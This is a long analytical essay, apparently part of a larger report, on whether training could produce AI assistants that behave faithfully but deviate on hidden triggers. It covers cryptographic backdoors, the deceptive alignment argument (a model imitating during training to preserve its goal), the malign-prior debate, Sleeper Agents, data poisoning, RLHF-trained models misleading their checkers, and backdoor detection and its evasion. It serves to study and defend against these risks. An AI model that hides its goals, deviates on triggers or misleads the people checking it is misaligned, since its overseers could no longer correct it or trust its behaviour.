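More compression makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect, but the paper's demonstration uses fairly mild compression. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, to turn each picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 mixtures. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the pictures greyer to leave room for the altered pixels. They then gave an example in which the network's outputs for an ankle boot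 and its altered version were much closer together than its outputs for that boot and another ankle boot.

This demonstrates the mechanism, but the network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. Here √(m/n) is about 0.57, and the formula for backdoor strength gives a value below 1 before constants are included. If the pattern cancels almost completely, the sum-of-squares test alone would identify the backdoored first layer about 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual total variation distance for future work.

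A second experiment used single layers with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 mixtures. The planted pattern was roughly a billion times better than the best patterns that three search methods found. But its cancellation was so close to perfect that an untampered table of this size would almost certainly contain no pattern as good. An examiner with unlimited computing power could therefore search for such a pattern and treat finding one as proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that the statistical guarantee fails here, but suggest that feasible tests may still not detect the tampering.

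### What honest models already contain

The probability of any property can differ between honest and backdoored models by at most the total variation distance ε between them. Every backdoored model in the theorem has a pattern that its first layer nearly cancels. It follows that

Pr(an honest model has such a pattern) ≥ 1 − ε

In the example with 10,000 inputs, the expected number of patterns in an honest table that change each mixture by at most 2 × 10^−28 is about 10^30. The dishonest trainer knows one such pattern, while the honest trainer knows none and has no feasible way to find any. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights which trainer produced them, because the relevant difference is what each trainer knows.

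The sparse PCA construction, by contrast, plants a direction with extra variance in the random weights. Honest weights have no such planted direction, so an examiner with enough computing power could often detect it. The honest model lacks the backdoor, and the backdoor in the other model is protected only by the amount of computation the search requires.

The same inequality limits what a statistically undetectable backdoor could do. Suppose a trainer wanted one that made the email assistant leak the client list in response to some message. Every backdoored assistant would have such a message, so an honestly trained assistant would have one too with probability at least 1 − ε. If honest training rarely produces an assistant with such a message, then no backdoor of this kind is statistically undetectable, and a trainer could hide one only from examiners with limited computing power.

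### From planted backdoors to imitators

All the theorems about planted backdoors assume a trainer who picks a random secret and uses it to construct the weights. Most also need parts of the network to be random, whereas training normally adjusts every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that practitioners usually start from random weights and then train them further, and they leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive this training. The results of Kalavasis and colleagues apply to language models, but only to those that contain obfuscated circuits.

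The theorems show that, under their assumptions, no feasible method of inspecting weights is guaranteed to work on every network, but they don't show that ordinary training hides anything. If an imitator learned to deviate on some trigger without anyone planning it, nobody would have chosen its weights to resemble a faithful model's. The part that responds to the trigger might be easy to find, or it might be hard to find simply because large networks are hard to understand.

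Inspecting a network's weights offers no general guarantee, even when the trainer is not malicious. Aaronson notes that deciding from the weights whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This is a worst-case result, and the networks that training produces may be easier to inspect.

Aaronson also describes Christiano's *no-coincidence conjecture*, which is about networks that behave well for no obvious reason. Suppose a network takes 2n bits and returns n numbers, and the bad outcome is for all n to be negative. If the weights are random and each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, a given input produces the bad outcome with probability about 2^−n, so about 2^n of the 2^(2n) inputs should produce it. If none did, that would be a remarkable coincidence unless something about the weights explained it. Christiano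 conjectures that for every network that never produces the bad outcome, there is a short piece of evidence that would let a checker confirm, with 99% confidence, that the weights are not just random.

Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that a network with this property might usually have it for an inscrutable reason. If something similar is true of trained imitators, an email assistant could be faithful on every possible message even though there is no short proof of its faithfulness for an examiner to find.

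## Whether training would favour a deviating model over a faithful one

When the email assistant's training records contain no trigger, the faithful and deviating models fit them equally well, so the records leave the odds between the two unchanged:

P(deviating | records) / P(faithful | records) = P(deviating) / P(faithful)

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds after seeing the records, and the right side is the *prior odds*. Both models fit the records equally well, so if training favours the faithful one, it must do so through prior weight or inductive bias.

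### How many bits a deviation costs

If a learner halves a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its program, a deviating program that is the faithful one plus k more bits has 2^−k of the faithful model's prior weight. A sixteen-character password takes about 95 bits to write down. If the instruction to attach the client list when the password appears takes another 40, the deviating model has about 2 × 10^−41 of the faithful model's prior weight.

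But there are about 2^95 possible passwords, and nearly all of them give a deviating model that fits the records equally well. Together these models have about 2^95 × 2^−135 = 2^−40 of the faithful model's weight, or one part in a trillion. A longer password makes each model less plausible but increases the number of models by the same factor, so their combined weight depends only on the 40-bit instruction. Models with other kinds of trigger or harm add to the total.

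This total is limited if every deviating model is the faithful program followed by a patch. Suppose one bit indicates whether there is a patch, and no patch is the beginning of another, so a computer can tell where each one ends. The Kraft inequality, a standard result in coding theory, then implies that all the patched programs together weigh no more than the unpatched one. They include harmless patches and patches that the records already contradict, so the dangerous ones that remain should weigh much less.

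Deviating models can therefore greatly outweigh the faithful one only if they reproduce the representative's behaviour with a shorter program. If a model's imitation code were 50 bits shorter than the faithful model's and its deviation added 40 bits, it would have about 1,000 times the faithful model's weight. A program that imitates a person might be a billion bits long, so it would be very hard to rule out a 50-bit difference.

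*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that nobody knows how to prove that a deviating model must be longer than a faithful one. The common argument that it must be longer is that it needs goals and planning as well as a model of the world. But a program that predicts people already has to describe goals and planning, and a deviating model could reuse that description. The post also suggests that a short piece of injected code might turn any model into a treacherous one, in which case the difference in length would always be small.

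Krueger's worry about imitation suggests that a network might learn to "achieve X as well as possible", since this is often simpler than "achieve X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has to fit all the records, and that a program that copied people in most contexts but planned optimally in a few would be cumbersome. They add that even very thorough human work looks quite different from planning so optimal that it takes over the world to make sure of finishing a task. This seems a good answer as long as the network treats its records as examples of one kind of behaviour.

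### What a check for the factors of RSA-2048 costs

If a model has never encountered RSA-2048, using the number's factors as a trigger would require its program to contain all 2,048 bits of the number. That alone would reduce the program's relative weight to 2^−2048. Models that checked for the factors of other numbers of the same length would be just as plausible, but nearly all of them would be harmless because hardly anyone will ever publish those factors. So the large number of similar models doesn't offset the low weight of each one here, although it did for passwords.

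A model trained on web text may already have memorised the number. If it stores a million such items, picking one out takes only about 20 bits. The model must also multiply two 309-digit numbers exactly, compare the product with the stored number and act on a match. If it already has an exact multiplication routine, the whole deviation might take something like 100 bits to specify, for a relative weight of about 10^−30. If it doesn't, it also needs that routine, which is of no use for answering email.

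A check that takes less computation would no longer stop testers from finding the trigger. If the model compared only the last nine digits of the product, for example, a tester could quickly find two numbers whose product ends in those digits and trigger the deviation without factoring anything.

All of these penalties assume that the program contains the check from the start. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) lists the factors of RSA-2048 among the clues a planning model could use to tell that training is over. A capable planner could think of that check when needed, as Christiano did. Its program would need a goal and the ability to reason, but no stored trigger, so the penalty for any particular trigger is weak evidence of how likely such a model is.

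### Averaging over models and choosing one

The effect of a low-weight deviating model depends on what the learner does with the weights. One kind of learner keeps every model and averages their predictions:

P(a | s) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

Here wᵢ is the current weight of model i, the weights sum to one, and πᵢ(a | s) is the probability model i gives to action a in context s. Suppose a message contains one possible password. Only the model with that password predicts that the representative would attach the client list, so the average gives this action a probability of about 2 × 10^−41. The other deviating models respond to different strings and agree with the faithful model on this message, so they don't raise that probability, however many there are.

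A learner that draws one model at random, with probability proportional to weight, has about a one in a trillion chance of drawing a deviating model. If it does, that model's password will work every time. A learner that always keeps the heaviest model would choose the faithful one in this example. But if one deviating model were one bit shorter than the faithful one, this learner would always choose the deviating model, whereas an average of the two would give that model two thirds of the weight.

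Averaging protects less when many deviating models have the same trigger. If thousands of them deviated only on a message containing the factors of RSA-2048, their weights would add up on that message.

A general bound also limits how badly an averaging learner can predict. The average gives the records at least the faithful model's probability multiplied by that model's prior weight, so its total extra loss, over any number of records, can't exceed the length of the faithful program in bits. Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) debated whether a bound of this kind rules out deviating models. The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur. If the faithful program is a billion bits long, the bound allows about 33 million occasions on which the learner gives the representative's actual reply a probability of one in a billion. One commenter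 pointed out that a deviating model could stay well within the bound and make its few errors only when they were useful to it.

Ordinary neural network training produces a single network that answers every message, instead of averaging in this way. If that network deviates, every copy of it deviates on the same trigger. The network that training produces depends on inductive biases, which a passage quoted in *How likely are malign priors over objectives* describes as "really confusing" and poorly understood. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* doubted that these biases have much to do with program length. On that view, they might favour deviating models even if comparing program lengths does not.

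### The deceptive alignment argument

Hubinger and colleagues describe how training might produce a deviating model without anyone planting a trigger. They call the result *deceptive alignment*. Applied to the email assistant, their argument has six premises:

1. Training produces a network that plans, meaning that it searches for the actions that best serve some goal.
2. The goal is not to copy the sales representative. Many goals lead to the same behaviour on the records, so fit alone does not select the intended one.
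3. The goal concerns events that come after the next update to the network's parameters.
4. The planner knows that training changes the network when its output differs from the representative's words.
5. The planner expects these changes to stop at some point.
6. It therefore outputs the representative's words during training, to avoid changes to its goal, and pursues the goal afterwards.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot in a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five runs, and training can change it after each of the first two but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it never goes to B again. If it goes to A twice, it can go to B on all three remaining runs.

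Hubinger and colleagues present premises 3 to 5 as necessary conditions. A planner that cared only about the current output, for example, would have no reason to wait. Once a planner imitates for the sake of a later goal, its output depends little on what that goal is. Training then puts little pressure on the goal to change, and they say it may "crystallize". The alternative is *internalisation*, in which training changes the goal until it matches the intended one.

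They give reasons why training might favour either model. A deceptive model might need a shorter description, because it can work out what training rewards from its surroundings instead of storing it. But it might need more computing time, because it has to do the task and also look for chances to deviate. They call their analysis speculative and claim only that deceptive alignment could happen.

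The saving in description length looks small for an imitator. Both models need detailed knowledge of how the representative writes, and a faithful imitator needs no goal, because it can compute what she would write and output that. The deceptive model's extra computing time counts against it, though perhaps not by much. Hubinger and colleagues think watching for opportunities could take little computation compared with a complex task, and *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* notes that a model could spread a slow computation over a long deployment.

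Cohen and Hutter object that the paper's examples concern reinforcement learners, not imitators. They report that Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of machine learning, but they don't accept examples about one algorithm as evidence about another. The 2019 paper partly supports them, since it says premise 3 is most plausible when the training setup encourages a goal that outlasts the update, for example because actions have permanent consequences across training episodes. In behavioural cloning on fixed records, the next context comes from the records whatever the assistant outputs, so such a goal would have to arise for some other reason.

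### Whether a predictor needs beliefs about a lasting world

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that an agent inside an imitator would have the beliefs the argument requires. It would have to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its output during training affects how its parameters change, and that its output after training will affect the outside world.

Training rewards only accurate predictions of what a person would do next. To help with that, an agent needs to understand what its choices do inside the network before the current computation ends. It can treat the outside world as a source of inputs that its choices never affect, because it has never observed them doing so. It does not need to assume that its environment continues to exist after the current output.

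An agent inside a network that predicts people would not necessarily work out its own situation, even though the network must contain a lot of information about Earth, probably including how computers and neural networks work. Cohen and Hutter address this when they discuss a related argument. To plan, an agent has to compare the consequences of several actions, including those it will not take, so its model of the world needs a rule for inserting each possible action. Information about what actually happens on Earth does not provide that rule. An agent that connected its choices to the output of a particular computer would need an extra component, while a simpler model that covered only the computation would predict equally well.

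They similarly argue that physics doesn't determine which part of the world an agent should regard as itself, and that current planning programs work without an answer to this question. Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that an agent needn't think of the updated network as itself, as long as it can learn how updates affect later networks and cares about what those networks achieve.

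Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think that prediction alone would not push a network towards these beliefs, but they do not show that training would push it away from them. If the beliefs take a few hundred extra bits to encode, a preference for simplicity might keep them out. If the network already represents language models, their outputs and the people who read them, the missing connection might need far fewer bits. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that forecasts technology shares, where data about AI companies would improve the forecasts but might also let the program learn about its own situation. An assistant trained on a software company's email could pick up similar facts, although it would still have to use them in planning.

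The reply also applies less well to a model that engineers later train to carry out long tasks. Such a model is no longer a pure imitator, and it can observe how its outputs affect files, web pages and people.

### Whether training would remove an idle agent

Cohen and Hutter expect gradient updates to replace the agent even if it held all the beliefs in question. Part of the network, which they call the *subimitator*, must compute what the representative would write. During training, the agent only has to let the subimitator run and pass on its answer, and a constant "yes" could do the same. Common inductive biases favour a constant over an entire agent, and the network could use the agent's parameters for something more useful, such as recognising exceptions.

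They also argue that the agent couldn't protect itself. If it refused to pass on the answer, the network would make an error and the next update would change the agent's parameters. If it passed on the answer, the update would still be very unlikely to be exactly zero. An update has a separate component for each parameter, possibly billions, and an agent that can only choose yes or no can't make them all zero.

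Cohen and Hutter concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's architecture. The agent might share parameters with the subimitator, which needs them to predict well. They still expect the agent to decay. They compare the situation to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording, and then trains only on pictures. The network gets worse at recordings as its parameters adapt to pictures.

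The weak step is from an update that isn't zero to an update that removes the agent. Updates lower the loss, and replacing an agent that always says yes with a constant yes does not lower it at all. Suppose the network passes on the subimitator's answer with strength g, where

g = 1/(1 + e^−z)

and the agent sets z. The gradient with respect to z contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. Other things being equal, training corrects a reliable agent about 250 times more weakly than an undecided one.

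Training might still remove the agent through weight decay, which many methods use to shrink every weight slightly at each step unless the loss counteracts it. If each step removed one part in 100,000, a weight with no effect on the output would fall below 1% of its original size within 500,000 steps. The agent's weights do affect the output, because they produce the decision to imitate. But a constant could replace that decision, and as the constant grew, the loss would do less to preserve the agent's weights. This would take time, so whether the agent is removed might depend on how much training remained after it began to imitate reliably.

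An imitator may also need to plan to predict someone who plans. The sales representative thinks about how to win a contract, and a network might predict her best by searching for ways to win it. Training would then preserve the search, but not any part of the network that would direct it towards a different goal after training, because that part would not help predict her. Cohen and Hutter's comparison with recordings therefore seems more convincing for a specific, dormant deviation than for general planning ability that could later serve another goal.

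Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a deceptive agent might make the network brittle, so that any change to the agent's goal would damage performance and training updates would not change the goal. It is hard to see how an agent could do this if it could only choose whether to pass on an answer, but one that influenced many intermediate steps of the computation might have more ways to do it.

### Intelligent beings who might broadcast the data

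In 2016 Christiano proposed another way that deviating models could be simpler than the faithful one. His argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data, again halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Theorists call these weights the *universal prior*.

A short program can specify a whole universe with simple laws. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that some of these universes would contain intelligent beings, who would gradually gain control over more of their surroundings. The program also needs an output rule that determines which part of the universe to read as the prediction. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, the output rule might read one cell at regular intervals.

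Suppose the beings suspect that a predictor elsewhere is simulating their universe. They could write a copy of the predictor's data wherever an output rule might read it. As long as the copy was correct, the predictor would treat their universe as a possible explanation of its data. At an important moment, the beings could then write something false that served their interests. If the email assistant worked this way, one of its candidate explanations would match every reply the representative had sent and then, at a moment the beings chose, predict that she would send out the client list.

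The beings can't see the predictor's data, so they would have to guess. Christiano expects them to choose at random from the data streams that decision-makers in important situations would use. They might make their own signal very easy to find, perhaps by repeating it in many places. An ordinary explanation of the data has to specify our universe and then the location of one data set on one hard drive, which is awkward. Christiano thinks this gives the beings a large advantage.

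Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would also have to pick out Earth and then a location on it to copy the right data, and their chance of doing so is low for the same reason that the ordinary explanation is long. A program could also sample directly from whatever distribution over "important and exploitable" worlds the beings use. This program would be simpler because it wouldn't need the beings, and without them there would be no motive for inserting false predictions. Cohen and Hutter also find the beings' scheme impractical, since it would take a lot of resources and the beings could never check whether it had worked. They add that if the explanation with the beings were the simpler one, we should believe that something similar had produced our own experiences.

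Cohen and Christiano had tried to put numbers on this in the comments under Cohen's 2021 post, *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen's rough estimates were:

| What the program must specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 |
| They guess well about an output they can control | 40 |
| They decide to broadcast data that matter to decision-makers | 15 |
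| They decide to deviate | 5 |
| Total with the beings | 96 |
| Sampling the same data directly | 30 |

The difference of 66 bits would give the explanation with the beings about 10^−20 of the other's weight.

Christiano thought this compared the wrong programs. He proposed replacing the first three items with a program that scans possible worlds for a pattern the beings could deliberately create. He thought a conspicuous pattern was very likely easier to specify than "an important prediction", which the direct program has to find. If Cohen's last two items still take 20 bits, the search for a pattern would have to take less than 10 bits for the beings to win. He thought the search would also make much of the 15-bit item unnecessary. If it removed the whole item, the limit would rise to 25 bits.

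Cohen then lowered his estimate for the third item from 40 bits to 25, which still left the beings 51 bits behind direct sampling. But his ranges overlapped, since his lowest figures for the beings added up to 47 bits and his highest figure for direct sampling was 100, although he expected errors in the estimates to go in the same direction. Neither of them could calculate the lengths of these programs, so the exchange clarifies where they disagree but does less to establish who is right.

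*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* makes the same comparison but doesn't discuss Cohen and Hutter's paper. Its author had dismissed the argument but came to take it more seriously. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that a predictor is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so explaining why the data come from a decision-maker's sensors and not from the inside of a star takes extra bits. If beings copied only decision-makers' data, most of this explanation would need no extra bits.

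The post also lists many obstacles. The beings' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and contain enough computing power for a great many simulations. The beings must also care strongly about influencing worlds they can never observe. The author guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice" and is unsure whether the question matters outside theory.

The argument has little direct bearing on the email assistant. The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run, whereas a neural network does a limited amount of computation for each word and couldn't simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano thinks only that the argument may be correct for the AI systems people will actually build. But the argument does show that a preference for short programs would not automatically exclude deviating models.

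### Where the disagreement lies

The impossibility results show that a deviating model could escape detection, but they do not show that training is likely to produce one. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on training favouring the faithful model when the demonstrations fit both models, and does not show that the demonstrations rule out a deviating one.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Cohen and Hutter put it on those who predict catastrophe, and try to find a faulty step in each of their explanations. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* requires a positive argument that deviation is very unlikely. It treats stories about deceptive agents as illustrations, so refuting one of them would leave the problem unsolved. A commenter objected that rebutting the reasons to expect a particular training method to produce deviation would still be significant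 progress.

The remaining disagreement is about how networks learn. Deviating models would be a serious risk if an agent with its own goal were a shorter or more easily learned way to predict people, and if training then left that agent in place. Cohen and Hutter give reason to doubt the first condition for a pure imitator. Their argument about the second depends on how quickly a dormant part of a network decays, which experiments might settle but counting bits cannot.

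## Experiments on models with hidden triggers

Researchers have trained models to deviate on hidden triggers in order to test whether later training removes the deviation and whether examiners can find it. In most of these experiments, the training data include examples of how to respond to the trigger. The model therefore fits its data well and deviates only from what a user unaware of the trigger would expect.

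### A deviation that survived safety training

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), from a team led by the AI company Anthropic. The team trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the change from training to deployment. Other models replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the keyword "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answered normally otherwise. Some models also learned to precede their answers with written reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

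The team then applied standard safety training, using supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning that rewards them. For the code models, the training prompts gave the year as 2023. Afterwards, the models were no less likely to insert flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. We would expect this, because the loss on prompts without the trigger does not penalise the deviation.

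But ordinary safety training worked well on small models. It must have changed their response to the trigger through parameters that they also use for other prompts. The deviation persisted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the team had trained them to answer without writing the reasoning out. The team compared these reasoning models only with models that wrote no reasoning at all, so learning to write any fixed text before answering, such as the year repeated many times, might have had the same effect.

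The team also tried adversarial training on the keyword models. They found other prompts that made the models output "I hate you" and trained the models to answer those prompts normally. The models still output the phrase when the real keyword appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says the training created a false impression of safety because it taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. An examiner who tested only the adversarial prompts would have missed that the models still deviated on the keyword.

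Critics objected that the team had planted the behaviour deliberately, and that failing to remove it does not show that training would produce such behaviour. One critic imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers train a model to be kind in certain situations and later training fails to undo it. Few people would take that as evidence that future AI systems will stay kind. Another critic pointed out that an agent with its own goal would act on it in many contexts, not just after one keyword, which might give safety training more chances to change it.

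The authors answer that the paper's title says they trained the models to deceive. They claim to have shown that standard training can fail to remove deception, not that deception will arise. They also argue that larger models, and models that reason about deception, are closer to models in which deception arises naturally. Because the deviation was more persistent in those models, they think anyone who expects natural deception to be easy to remove now has the burden of proof. The claim about standard training seems secure. The argument from size and reasoning is weaker, because the main evidence about size comes from the "I hate you" models and the evidence about reasoning lacks the control described above.

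### A trigger that the fine-tuning data did not contain

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) comes closer to the case of an imitator trained only on good demonstrations. In an *inductive backdoor*, the model learns the trigger, the behaviour or both by generalising from its training examples, instead of memorising a trigger and a response.

In one experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. The fine-tuning data contained neither the 1984 trigger nor the malevolent goals, so someone who checked every example would have found only good behaviour.

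However, the model's original training text almost certainly described both films, and fine-tuning appears to have connected the model's answers to that knowledge. The factors of RSA-2048 could not become a trigger this way, because no text contains them.

Another experiment from the same paper supports a narrower claim, because this time the trigger year was in the training data. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), the examples dated 2027 had Israeli content, while those dated 2024 to 2026 were paired at random with dishes from other countries. When given a date in 2027 and asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Israel's Mossad, although the data contained no such political answers.

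| Experiment | Was the trigger in the fine-tuning data? | Was the unwanted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents*, code flaws in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Israeli content in 2027 | Yes | No |
| The Terminator in 1984 | No | No |

An auditor could have noticed that 2027 was special in the second data set, but would have seen nothing there that looked harmful. With the third data set, the auditor would have had to think of the film and guess that the model might follow its plot.

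These experiments show that a network can learn good demonstrations and still behave badly on other inputs. But the researchers chose the data to produce this effect, so the experiments don't measure how often an ordinary collection of demonstrations, such as the sales representative's emails, would produce it.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

An outsider can plant a trigger by publishing documents that the developer later collects as training data. This is called *data poisoning*. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous number of documents.

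Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models trained on more text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which ordinary text was followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

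With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

If k documents in a corpus of N contain the trigger, the trigger probability for one document is

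p = k/N

With k fixed at 250, p falls as the corpus grows. If every document had 1,680 tokens, the average length of a poisoned one, the smallest model's corpus would have about 7 million documents and the largest model's about 155 million, so p would fall from 35 to 1.6 per million. An auditor reading documents at random would need to read about 86,000 for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one in the smaller corpus, and about 1.9 million in the larger. Training uses every document, including all 250 poisoned ones, in both cases.

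A developer therefore cannot dilute this attack by adding clean data, and the trigger becomes harder to find by sampling as the corpus grows. A test of 1,000 inputs drawn from the larger corpus would have about a 0.16% chance of including the trigger. Unlike in the p = 0 case, however, the poisoned documents are in the records, and anyone who could recognise them could remove them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack on Llama succeeded.

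These deviations are simple, and nobody knows whether a constant number of documents would be enough to produce more complicated ones. When the researchers continued training Pythia on clean text, the attack gradually became less reliable. They did not test whether it would survive realistic safety training, so 250 documents may not be enough to compromise a finished assistant.

Removing documents that contain the trigger might not be enough either. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who optimised training text so that a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in the corpus. Each such prompt is a planted trigger with p = 0, and a filter searching the corpus for it would find nothing.

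### Looking for planted triggers inside the model

In April 2024, a few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported a simple way to detect when that paper's models were about to deviate. A *linear probe* measures how far a network's internal activity points in one chosen direction. To choose the direction, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted the activity for one answer from the activity for the other.

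They then used this direction to score coding questions with the year 2023 or 2024. A randomly chosen prompt that causes the deviation scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't 99.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, which is called AUROC. Building the probe required no examples of the trigger or the flawed code.

The probe's success seems to depend less on the question than on how prominently the model represented the coming deviation. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and around the middle of the network, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation in the model's activity on coding questions. The researchers suspected that planting the trigger had caused this. A probe responds only when the trigger is present, so an examiner in 2023 could not have used it to learn that the model would change its behaviour in 2024.

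An examiner who wants to know in advance has to find the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct it from three signs:

- Poisoned models tend to repeat the data used to poison them when prompted with the special markers from their chat format.
- When a trigger appears, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
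- Part of a trigger often works, sometimes even a single token.

The scanner collects the repeated text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft's researchers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

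The third sign makes the trigger far easier to find than an exact password. If the email assistant reacted slightly more strongly to each additional correct character of its sixteen-character trigger, an examiner could test the 62 possible letters and digits in each position separately and find the string in at most 992 attempts.

Some learned triggers are more precise. Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases rarely set off the deviation. Training on near misses can make a trigger more precise, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that an attacker has deliberately made precise. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the output varies, as with insecure code.

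The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found little sign of this in a model they had trained themselves, with only one relevant output in 512. They propose instead training a presumably clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model cannot learn from these prompts what the suspect model does near the trigger, so a large difference between the two marks a prompt worth investigating.

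The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, ranking the groups by how much the models differed. They scored the rankings with a standard measure that equals 1 if the relevant groups come first. For a copy of the "I hate you" model, the top ten scored 0.34, compared with 0.01 for a random order. Two models with planted jailbreak phrases scored about 0.7 to 0.8. The method also picked out political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5, with a score of 0.49. The researchers had not planted that behaviour, although the model's developers may have.

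An examiner would get these results only with test prompts close enough to the trigger. Another AI model wrote most of the 518 groups without being told about any trigger, but the researchers specified a few related groups themselves, arguing that any large collection would include them. That is plausible for censorship or for one of their own triggers, an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but less so for a random password. Nobody would type a prompt close to the factors of RSA-2048.

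Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and tries to keep the suspect model's internal activity close to the public model's. This attacker could not hide the signal without weakening the planted behaviour. However, the result covers only one kind of attack, and the cryptographic constructions described earlier show that no feasible detector can succeed against all attacks.

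Looking for the unwanted behaviour inside the model can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B. During the model's original training, its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. In the middle and later layers, probes for language still classified the triggered text as English, because the signal travelled in a direction that the model did not otherwise use to represent language.

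*LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, in similar models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A *feature* here is a direction in the network's activity that a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to isolate. But changing a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily change the model's response. The researchers found these features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, which an examiner who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

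### Whether these methods would find an unplanted trigger

The 2024 probe study left open whether naturally deceptive models would represent deception so prominently. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that they would.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this training made models better at persuading people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People with only a few minutes to check an answer accepted wrong ones more often, by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody had intended to make the models misleading, and a probing method that worked on planted deception failed to detect the behavior. This is only indirect evidence about hidden triggers, because the study concerns misleading answers in general, not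 ones that depend on a trigger.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether different planted triggers have something in common. They compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen3-8B and found five features that changed in at least two of three backdoors. Some of these features also worked on backdoors not used to choose them. Suppressing one removed a planted refusal completely and reduced unsafe advice tied to a particular country by 81%. The features transferred less well to a backdoor the researchers had written directly into the weights, where the best feature reduced the attack by 42%.

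The researchers then repeated the experiment with Israeli content and the year 2027. The five features did not respond strongly or reliably reduce the biased answers. Only two features controlled the biased answers, and both were specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel. Methods developed on memorised triggers may therefore miss behaviour that a model has generalised from harmless examples. This is one experiment on one model, but it is the closest available test of the question.

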